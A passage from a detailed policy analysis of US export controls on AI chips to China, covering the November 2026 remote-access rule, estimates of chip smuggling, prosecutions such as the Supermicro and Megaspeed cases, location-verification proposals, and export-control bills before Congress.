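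The limit looks low to a cloud company. Nvidia sells B200s in racks of 72, so fewer than five racks are enough to exceed it. A large provider in Singapore could reach the limit by serving many Chinese games and software companies, even if none of them is training anything notable. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping the computing power for such customers separate from the rest. It also suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS combines sites when applying it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

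Both complaints arise partly from measuring data centres, although the concern is about customers. A limit on the total computing power each Chinese company may rent would be harder to avoid by splitting orders, and would not penalise a provider for having many small clients. But no single provider could apply this limit, because providers do not know what their customers rent elsewhere. The government would have to collect reports from all providers, as Biden's proposal would have begun to do.

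### Can operators know who owns their customers?

Under the rule, sellers, foundries and data centres are expected to investigate their customers and check for any "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the embargoed countries. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by refusing to ask.

That is a reasonable demand for the largest deals. A cluster worth $2.5 billion usually has a main tenant, and the operator's bank will want to know who it is before lending. The demand is much harder to meet when resellers are involved. A Chinese lab can rent from a Singaporean company that rents from a Malaysian one, and Nvidia may see only the Malaysian company. Mondaq, commenting on BIS's guidance of May 2026, advised exporters to identify a buyer's parent company and headquarters before shipment. Under the new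 rule, exporters also have to consider the buyer's customers, who can change every month.

Megaspeed shows that a company's formal headquarters can be a poor guide to its ties to China. It was nominally Singaporean, but according to Grunewald, Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as security. Reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and were told that most of the directors were based in China. The 2023 test depended on where Megaspeed really had its headquarters. Under the new test, a seller that knew about its dealings with Alibaba would need a licence even if Megaspeed really were headquartered in Singapore. This is probably the rule's biggest improvement, though BIS still has to prove what the seller knew.

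### Was the earlier renting always legal?

BIS also made statements about the legal status of data centres that had already served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable" and warns operators to assess the risk of enforcement. Whether a licence was required matters for past sales as well as future ones, since a company that needed one and didn't get it could face penalties.

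The 2023 rule is somewhat ambiguous because it required a licence for chips going abroad "for" an entity with Chinese headquarters. BIS could argue that a hall full of servers built to one Chinese tenant's order is "for" that tenant, even if a Malaysian company owns the servers. Operators can reply that BIS's example was a Chinese cloud provider, not the customer of a foreign one, and that BIS treated renting as outside the rules in its 2009 and 2014 opinions. The May 2025 guidance also supports the operators, because it would have been odd for BIS to warn specifically about models for weapons and military intelligence if all large-scale renting to Chinese companies already needed a licence.

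Based on the published texts, the operators seem to have the stronger argument in ordinary cases. Their argument is weaker for a company like Megaspeed if its Chinese customer financed the chips and had a claim on the business that owned them. BIS would then be arguing that the company supposedly renting out the chips was really its customer's buying agent.

### Was renting useful as a lever?

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, argues that the Malaysian route was legal by design and that the US government chose it for good reasons. There is a serious case for this. Chips in Malaysia are outside Beijing's control. The US can cut off new supplies to the operator and press the host government to act, but it can do neither effectively once a chip is in Shenzhen. The rent also goes to companies outside China, and Chinese developers keep writing software for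 Nvidia's chips rather than Huawei's.

In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) support some restrictions but worry that politicians are not thinking through the consequences. A Chinese lab that loses access to rented chips might buy Huawei chips or smuggled ones instead, and the US would then have less influence over the lab.

But cutting off access works much better against some uses than others. If a company uses rented chips to run a service, the service slows down or stops when the operator cuts it off. If it uses them to train a model, it can copy the weights home when the run finishes, and nothing the US does to the data centre will get them back. The US would have had to act before or during the training, but to do that it needed to know who was training what, and it had no general requirement for anyone to report this.

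The strongest reason to think that the US should have acted earlier is that, without a reporting duty, it let Chinese companies rent chips abroad but got little of the control that was supposed to justify doing so. A reporting duty in 2023, covering foreign buyers of Nvidia chips as well as American cloud companies, would have cost much less than a ban and left the US free to cut off access later.

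A lack of legal power is a weak excuse for not acting earlier. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) refers to a perceived gap in BIS's authority, which a bill in Congress would fill. Yet BIS issued the November 2026 rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, using the kind of end-use control it had applied to Chinese supercomputers in October 2022. Biden's officials could have used the same method in 2023. BIS still can't use it to restrict data centres in the United States, because nobody exports the chips inside them. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad.

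The delay in restricting this use is easier to defend under Biden than under Trump. In October 2023 most of Malaysia's data centres did not exist yet, and officials were still trying to stop Nvidia from selling the A800 directly to China, which it was reasonable to deal with first. By January 2025 the scale of construction in Malaysia was public, and the Diffusion Rule's caps would have slowed it, although they did not directly address the renting of chips. Trump's officials dropped those caps and then left most sales to Malaysia without a licence requirement for eighteen months, during which ByteDance arranged access to its 36,000 Blackwell chips.

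The timing of the rule on remote access to chips seems to have depended on politics. Four days before BIS released it, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Treasury Secretary Bessent had just said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

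### The first weeks

Companies reacted before the 90 days ended. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by Chosun Biz, a South Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver existing orders. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects.

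A complete halt goes further than the rule, which allows sales with a licence and exempts American buyers in those countries from the destination requirement. Nvidia may be especially cautious after the Megaspeed affair, so some of these shipments could resume once BIS starts granting licences. Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business since the rule came out, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI. The delayed deals may still go ahead.

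The effect on Chinese labs is less clear, because existing services can continue until 17 February. SemiAnalysis expects the labs to do more of their training inside China and to use foreign data centres mainly for running finished models. That would fit BIS's limit, which restricts large clusters but not small, separate sites. More training in China would also increase the labs' demand for chips there, which they can get from Huawei, from Nvidia under licence, or from smugglers.

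## How did restricted chips reach China, and was enforcement too weak?

AI chip smuggling was small in scale when Biden's controls were new. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would enter China illegally that year. Estimates for the years since run to hundreds of thousands. Jensen Huang insisted for much of that time that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026, back as Nvidia's chief executive, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

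### From a legal sale to a Chinese server room

Most known schemes start with a sale that looks legal. A company outside China orders Nvidia servers, and brokers then move them to China through other countries, often with false papers. Grunewald observes that the buyer is usually a little-known firm that orders far more chips than it has any clear use for. Nanos and colleagues believe that more of the chips are re-exported from the United States than from anywhere else.

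C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, searched public records and found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. These totals are far smaller than the estimates below, but only careless smugglers appear in such records.

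Inside China the trade is fairly open, because selling these chips is not illegal there. In a CNAS working paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) report that smuggled chips in 2024 cost not much more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. This suggests that enforcement was weak, since an effective ban should have made the chips scarce and expensive.

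### How many chips?

Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Their probabilistic model extrapolates from known cases, mainly by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might handle. As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. They admit that this data is patchy and probably unreliable. Elsewhere they write that the evidence strongly suggests at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, a more confident claim than their own range, which starts at 10,000.

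Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. That median estimate would be about a third of all China's AI computing power.

Epoch reached this figure in two ways and blended the results. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say disappeared from legitimate supply chains, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It discounted these for false reports and for chips that never arrived, then scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody detected. Its median assumption is that investigators and reporters detect a quarter of all diversion. The median from this method, about 530,000, is roughly what one would get if 130,000 of the alleged chips had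 really reached China:

130,000 ÷ 0.25 = 520,000

The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate. The same calculation gives 1.3 million at a rate of 10% and about 160,000 at 80%. Epoch considers this whole range plausible, and it based its central figure partly on how often the authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite unlike chip smuggling.

The other method starts from the Chinese market, as the CNAS model did. Epoch assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers operated in 2024 and that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Epoch then adds an estimate for chips that never pass through these sellers. The median is about 700,000 H100 equivalents for both years.

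SemiAnalysis estimates the total from the top down, using a commercial model that tracks where AI chips go after they leave the factory. Patel and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Gigawatts measure power, so the number of chips depends on how much each type draws. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives "up to 1.5 million", which works out to one kilowatt per chip. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, and a B200 server about 14. Ignoring cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s, or about 860,000 B200s, which have the computing power of nearly 2 million H100s.

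| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | To November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | About 1.2 to 2 million H100 equivalents, depending on the chip |

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch's median estimate for 2024 alone is 169,000 smuggled chips, close to the CNAS figure. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from 2025, when smuggling grew and moved to newer chips. Epoch estimates that the 280,000 chips smuggled that year had the computing power of 480,000 H100s, because about half were Blackwells.

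Trade figures for 2026 help explain SemiAnalysis's larger number. Nanos and colleagues point out that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of that gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first ships them. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as a Taiwanese export to China only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical for an eight-chip AI server and far too much for an ordinary one.

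SemiAnalysis puts this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If it consisted entirely of eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, it would amount to

11,000,000,000 ÷ 400,000 × 8 = 220,000 chips

If the chips were all B200s, they would equal about 500,000 H100s. Adding that to Epoch's median for earlier years gives roughly 1.2 million, at the bottom of the range implied by SemiAnalysis's figure. This rough comparison suggests that the estimates may be compatible.

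Each method has a different weakness. A top-down count can include chips that weren't smuggled but are in a warehouse or an unreported data centre. Two companies, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nine-tenths of Epoch's total of alleged cases. Without Megaspeed, for which the evidence is thinner, the total is about 171,000 H100 equivalents.

I give the most weight to Epoch's range because Epoch combines evidence from both ends of the trade and states its assumptions. Even the low end, 290,000, is about seven times the number of H200s that Grunewald thinks had entered mainland China under licence by early November 2026.

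### The prosecutions

The first big American cases were small next to these totals. In 2025 prosecutors brought charges over ALX Solutions, a California company to which Epoch attributes about 1,600 H100s, and Janford Realtor, a Florida company to which it attributes 400 A100s. Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty in a case involving 1,776 H100s that are thought to have reached China.

The Supermicro case is much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang with conspiring to divert servers to China. They allege that a front company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion worth of servers and that most of them went on to China. Epoch notes that the indictment puts a specific value on only $510 million of the diverted servers, which allegedly reached China in April and May 2025. Grunewald checks the prosecutors'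 claim against data-centre capacity. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand, where the buyer reportedly was, has only a few hundred in total.

On 8 December 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against a third man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors say he used his own companies to hide the real customers, and that one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar. They also allege that the conspirators set up "dummy" servers to satisfy US inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. No court has yet tested these allegations, as Liaw is awaiting trial and Chang and Shao are fugitives.

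Singapore and Taiwan have also brought cases. Singapore arrested three men in 2025 over servers worth $390 million. The chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, is accused there of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. In Taiwan, indictments reported in December 2026 describe 64 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips that were sent to Japan on their way to China. Paperwork problems led the authorities to 56 of the servers, but eight got through, according to *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China* (Morales, 2026).

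### Megaspeed

The new American indictment also concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026. Prosecutors allege that the three men diverted servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers, some of whom had ties to the Chinese military. Megaspeed is not a defendant and denies smuggling.

Much of the earlier suspicion of Megaspeed came from a count of its chips. Late in 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had reportedly imported. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. In written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that he had not believed Megaspeed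 was diverting chips, and that Nvidia would keep investigating.

Nvidia's explanation could be true, because a chip missing from a data centre isn't necessarily in China. But it would mean Megaspeed was storing perhaps $1.7 billion of hardware while customers everywhere were short of it, which would be odd. A count months later also can't show where the chips had been in the meantime.

The Megaspeed case changed policy faster than years of estimates had, largely because of Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule on rented chips the first policy response to the scandal. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that criticism of Huang also pushed members of both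 parties to back export control bills that had been waiting for months. Lawmakers had good reasons to act before the scandal, so the argument for tighter enforcement doesn't depend much on whether the allegations are true.

### What BIS had to work with

In 2025, BIS was trying to stop a multibillion-dollar trade with a budget of $191 million that also had to cover licensing and rule-writing. Grunewald and Fist found that its enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, although Biden had given it far more to do after Russia invaded Ukraine and after the first chip controls. In just three cases reported by newspapers, smugglers probably made a profit of more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget.

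In mid-2025 BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. In May 2024 it reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also limit what American officials can investigate inside China, so BIS has to catch most chips before they get there.

BIS's shortage of money began under Biden, though Congress sets the budget. Trump's White House asked for $313 million for 2026, a 64% increase, and Congress approved a smaller increase. The administration handled licences less well. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck at BIS, in what one official called the longest backlog in more than 30 years. A few months later the head of BIS was reportedly pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster. Delays frustrate honest exporters, but staff who rush are more likely to miss a front company.

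American sellers also had little legal incentive to question their buyers closely. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges only if an exporter broke the rules willfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without showing that a company knew about a violation, but Grunewald and Fist report that it has been reluctant to do so. The staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended in December 2024 that BIS treat a company that ignores clear warning signs as having known about the violation.

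The largest penalties suggest that BIS has become tougher on big companies under Trump:

| Company | Year | Penalty | For supplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 2023 | $300 million | Hard drives to Huawei |
| GlobalFoundries | 2024 | $0.5 million | Chips to an affiliate of SMIC |
| Cadence | 2025 | About $140 million | Design software to a Chinese military university |
| Applied Materials | 2026 | About $252 million | Chipmaking machines to SMIC, through South Korea |

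Seagate paid the most, but its fine was only about a quarter of the value of the drives it had sold. Applied Materials paid about twice the value of its shipments. In the December 2024 discussion recorded by Welch and Schneider, Jordan Schneider complained that nobody had been meaningfully punished for pushing the limits of the chip rules. He wanted BIS to copy the Treasury, which has fined banks billions of dollars for breaking sanctions. The Applied Materials penalty partly addresses his complaint, but it came several years after the shipments, which took place mostly under Biden. None of these four fines was for smuggled AI chips.

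Enforcement was too weak under both presidents. Biden's officials wrote ambitious rules without the staff to enforce them. Trump's officials have brought the largest smuggling cases and imposed heavier fines, but smuggling also grew quickly in 2025. One reason may be that Trump restricted the H20 that April, which left Chinese buyers with fewer legal options. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over the next three months. Tightening a rule without adding inspectors can increase smuggling.

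### Should BIS wait for proof?

More staff would help BIS find violations, but the agency would still have to decide how much evidence it needs before stopping a sale. Gregory Allen compared Huawei's chip plants to a suspected spy, and the comparison also applies to chip buyers. BIS can let a company keep buying until the agency can prove wrongdoing, which Allen calls the law-enforcement approach, or it can cut the company off on suspicion, which is the counterintelligence approach.

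Waiting is a problem because chips can cross a border in days, while a criminal case takes months or years. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that half a billion dollars' worth of servers reached China in about two months. They brought charges ten months later. Proof is also unusually hard to get when the evidence is in a Chinese data centre. For instance, it took a private firm's teardown to show that TSMC had made chips for Huawei.

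A serious problem with acting on suspicion is that the suspicion can be wrong. If Nvidia is right that it eventually found Megaspeed's chips, a ban over the 50,000 that seemed to be missing would have punished Megaspeed for something it hadn't done. Foreign companies have few ways to challenge such a decision in an American court. A low standard of proof also makes it easier for officials to single out a company for commercial reasons, or to spare one before a summit.

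BIS doesn't need a new law to act earlier. It can add an organisation to the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe that the organisation poses a significant risk, and Epoch notes that BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the alleged front company long before the indictment. Suspicion should probably be enough to pause new shipments, because BIS can release a delayed order later but can't retrieve a smuggled chip. BIS should probably need stronger evidence to put a company on the Entity List, because that does more lasting damage. This approach works only if innocent buyers can clear themselves quickly, ideally by showing where their chips are.

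### Checking where a chip is

One way to do that is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, which recent Nvidia chips already have, and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply puts an upper limit on the chip's distance:

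maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer.

This would defeat the trick alleged in the Supermicro case, because a dummy server has no key and can't sign the message. It would also be much cheaper than sending one of BIS's six officers to count machines. Grunewald and Fist want chip designers to build the feature into their software, and suggest that BIS could make periodic checks a condition of export licences. Nvidia now has a system, Fleet Intelligence, that it says helps detect smuggling. The Chip Security Act, which is before Congress, would require some form of location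 check.

The method can show that a chip is outside China much more easily than that it is inside. A slow response may be due to network congestion, and a chip that doesn't respond may be broken, switched off or in a building with no outside connection. Near a border, the trusted server has to be close to the chip. A server in Singapore, for example, could do little to confirm that a chip was in northern Vietnam rather than China. And if someone extracted a chip's key, a cheap device in Malaysia could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

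A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A chip that responds promptly from Johor could be in use by a Chinese lab, which was generally legal until November 2026. The check gives BIS an early warning of smuggling and a serial number that leads to the company that sold the chip, but it doesn't bring the chip back.

To trace a smuggled chip, BIS needs to know who was supposed to have it. Grunewald and Fist propose that exporters notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owner, which they think it could require under its existing powers. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* goes further and proposes that only certified distributors and preapproved shipping firms be allowed to handle the chips. Much of this would cost little compared with the hardware.

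## Which tighter controls has Congress tried to make law?

BIS wrote nearly all the chip and equipment controls as rules, which an administration can undo without Congress. Trump's officials dropped Biden's Diffusion Rule that way and have reversed their own decisions on the H20 and the Affiliates Rule. Lawmakers who want tighter controls have therefore tried to write them into law.

Many Democrats fear that Trump will trade the controls away. Senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to pressure him during his September 2026 meeting with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Republicans who trust Trump still have reason to doubt the Commerce Department. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Trump approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled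 them. If their sources are right, the department may hold up a tighter rule even when the president wants it.

Export control bills rarely pass on their own, so their sponsors try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Export Control Reform Act became law that way in 2018.

### The GAIN AI Act

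The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the 2026 defence bill in October 2025. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Warren led the effort. Before selling advanced AI chips to China or another embargoed country, a company would have had to certify that it had offered them to American customers first and had no unfilled orders from those customers.

The act would not have banned sales to China. Nvidia would have had little left to sell there while American customers wanted every chip it could make, but in a glut the act would have restricted almost nothing. That is an odd basis for a security control, because a chip in a Chinese data centre is just as dangerous when American buyers have all they want. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft, which both buy enormous numbers of Nvidia chips, supported the act.

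Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the act addressed a problem that did not exist. The Business Times reports that Nvidia led the lobbying against the act, with White House support. Negotiators left the act out of the final defence bill that December.

A month later, BIS adopted part of the idea by making H200 sellers certify that sales to China would not delay American orders. But BIS can remove that condition at any time, whereas changing the GAIN AI Act would have taken another vote in Congress.

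### The AI Overwatch Act

On 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales, Brian Mast introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Before approving a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China or a few other countries, BIS would have to send the application to two congressional committees and wait 30 days. Congress could block the sale in that time by passing a joint resolution. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, notes that Congress has reviewed arms sales in this way since 1976.

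The bill covers chips by memory bandwidth as well as TPP. A data-centre chip that reads memory at 1,400 gigabytes per second or more would need review. The H20 reads at about 4,000, so the bill would close the gap that let Nvidia sell it under the 2023 rule.

In June, Mast offered a tougher version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It kept the review for chips like the H200 but required BIS to refuse every licence for a more powerful group of chips. Negotiators kept changing the bill until December, so the June text shows how the system might work but not the exact wording of the final law.

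| Data-centre chip | TPP (approximate) | Treatment in the June 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | Congressional review |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | Congressional review |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | BIS must refuse |
| Any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 | 4,800 or more | BIS must refuse |

Mast set the main limit at a TPP of 21,000, the figure BIS had chosen in January. He added a performance density limit of 21, which the H200 also passes. Its die has an area of about 814 square millimetres:

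15,824 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

The provision in the last row of the table would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip for China just below 21,000 TPP. Nvidia could still apply to sell the H200, but not a new chip with a third of its TPP. This makes sense if the aim is to let Nvidia sell existing models without starting another round of redesigns like those that produced the A800 and H20.

The June version would also have cancelled existing licences for chips going to Chinese companies, including those BIS has granted for the H200. BIS would then have had to refuse new applications until two weeks after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, so the department could largely decide how long the freeze lasted.

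Other parts of the bill became weaker between December and June. The original required BIS to certify that there was enough high-bandwidth memory and other components to meet all American demand, a condition that would have been very hard to meet during a shortage. The June version required it to certify only that a sale would not harm the US defence industrial base, including the supply of chips and memory to American buyers.

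Mast's June text also left out the fast-track procedures for a resolution of disapproval. The original text would have given priority in the House to a motion to consider such a resolution, and the Senate would have followed its procedures for arms sales. Without these procedures, congressional leaders could let the 30 days run out by not scheduling a vote.

Even a successful vote might not stop a sale, because the president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override any of them. In August 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a House Democrat, introduced a stricter bill that, according to Congress.wiki, would have blocked each shipment unless Congress passed a resolution to allow it.

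The review would therefore be more useful for exposing bad sales than for blocking them. Mast published this year's licensing figures only in November, months after BIS had approved the sales. Under his bill, the committees would have seen in advance the number of chips, the buyer, the licence conditions and the analysis behind BIS's certifications. Someone would probably have asked about Tencent's place on the Pentagon's list before BIS approved chips for the company.

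The bill would also loosen one control. American companies that BIS designated as trusted could put chips in their own data centres in most countries without a licence. In return, they would have to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, meet security standards, check their customers and undergo annual audits. These conditions resemble those in Biden's Diffusion Rule, which Trump's officials called burdensome.

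The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Chairman Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act on 21 January 2026. Its sponsors included the chairmen of the House committees on intelligence and China, and its outside supporters included American Compass, a conservative think tank, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. House Democrats introduced a rival bill on the same day as Mast's, but the Senate version of Mast's bill has two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026).

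Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The final defence bill, from December, appears softer in one way. It would bar Blackwell-class sales to China for only 18 months (The Business Times reports at least 18 months), while Mast's June ban on the most powerful chips had no end date.

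If Trump signs the bill this month, the 18-month ban would end in June 2028. By then Nvidia will have replaced Blackwell as its best product, and supporters of sales could call the B200 an old chip, as they did the H200. The ban would still stop Trump from agreeing with Xi, at one of their next few meetings, to allow sales of a reduced Blackwell. At present, the only barrier to such a deal is a BIS presumption of denial.

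### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act deals with chips after they leave the factory. The version that Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced in May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department six months to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. It would also have required sellers to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorised place or tampered with. Members of both parties introduced a House version.

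No current rule requires location checks on chips. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring them, and Nvidia has since developed software that can do them, but BIS has left their use voluntary. The proposed law would make them mandatory, so neither BIS nor Nvidia could decide against them. The final defence bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

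Nvidia has objected mainly on security grounds, arguing publicly in August 2025 that "kill switches" and backdoors in chips would be a gift to hackers. That is a good argument against remote shutdown but a much weaker one against Cotton's original requirement, because a location check doesn't give anyone control over the chip. But his bill also told officials to study further security features that they might later make mandatory, so Nvidia had some reason to worry.

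The Chinese government has used the same fear against Nvidia. China's internet regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking when it summoned the company over the H20 in July 2025. A mandatory feature would give Beijing another reason to steer companies towards Huawei. But this matters only for legal sales to China, and the bill mainly targets chips that were never supposed to go there. Of the three bills, this one seems to offer the most benefit relative to its drawbacks.

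### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would override both administrations' decision to exempt Japan, the Netherlands and other countries from US controls on foreign chipmaking equipment. It would give the main equipment-making allies a deadline to match US controls. If they missed it, BIS would have to extend US jurisdiction to their companies' machines.

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, offered a detailed version in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It sets out a schedule, counted from the day the act becomes law:

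- Within 90 days, officials identify the most important "chokepoint" machines and the Chinese plants that make advanced chips.
- Within 120 days, they report to Congress on their talks with allies.
- Within 240 days, BIS restricts American chokepoint machines for all of China. Officials also certify that the allies have done the same, or name those that haven't.

When deciding what counts as a chokepoint, officials would consider whether China or another country of concern already makes a comparable machine in large numbers. This partly addresses toolmakers' fear of losing sales to Chinese substitutes, because the act concentrates on machines without such substitutes. The act would also require a licence to service equipment at advanced Chinese plants.

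If allies did not comply, BIS could remove the exemption or restrict the American parts in their machines. ASML is particularly exposed to restrictions on parts because it gets many of its deep ultraviolet light sources from Cymer, a San Diego company it owns. BIS would also have to write to the heads of foreign toolmakers to explain the new controls and the penalties for breaking them, which can include up to 20 years in prison under US law.

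The April version of the bill was less strict than the original. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the original gave allies 150 days and put a blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines, which cool a wafer to cut very deep, narrow holes, mainly for memory chips. The April version dropped that ban and gave allies up to 300 days, including one 60-day extension.

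Chinese buyers can use that time to stockpile. In 2024 they paid the five largest toolmakers $38 billion. At the same rate, their purchases over the basic 240 days would come to

38 × 240 ÷ 365 ≈ $25 billion

Only part of that would be for chokepoint machines, but buyers who expect a ban would naturally buy those first. Under the April text, officials could extend the deadline only after showing that they had taken steps against this risk.

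Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the version of the act in the final defence bill is weaker than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that companies can now sell to China. The ban would change the equipment rules more than anything BIS has done since December 2024.

American toolmakers have mixed interests in the MATCH Act because they would lose Chinese sales but already face stricter rules than ASML and Tokyo Electron. Pete Ricketts, a Republican sponsor, says in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that the existing system "puts American companies last" and is a "patchwork of entity-based restrictions" that front companies can easily evade.

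The April version has a clause to protect American companies from being restricted alone. Under this clause, the act cannot be read as requiring US controls that allied controls do not match in practice. An administration that wanted to avoid a fight with the Dutch might cite the clause as a reason to do nothing, although another part of the act directs BIS to extend US controls to allies' machines if the allies do not cooperate.

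The Dutch and Japanese governments have good reason to object. In September 2024 the Dutch took over licensing for two older immersion machines, including the NXT:1980i, that the US had been controlling. The MATCH Act would let the two governments keep making licensing decisions only if those decisions matched the US's. If US officials judged that an ally had weakened its controls, even just by granting licences more freely, they would have to reimpose US controls within 60 days. That might produce the alignment the US wants, but it would treat two partners as subordinates. The five-year expiry in the April version may make the bill a little easier to accept.

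### The remote-access provision

The defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips, McGuire said. BIS already restricted much of this access in its November rule. A statute would make it harder for BIS to drop the restriction in a trade deal.

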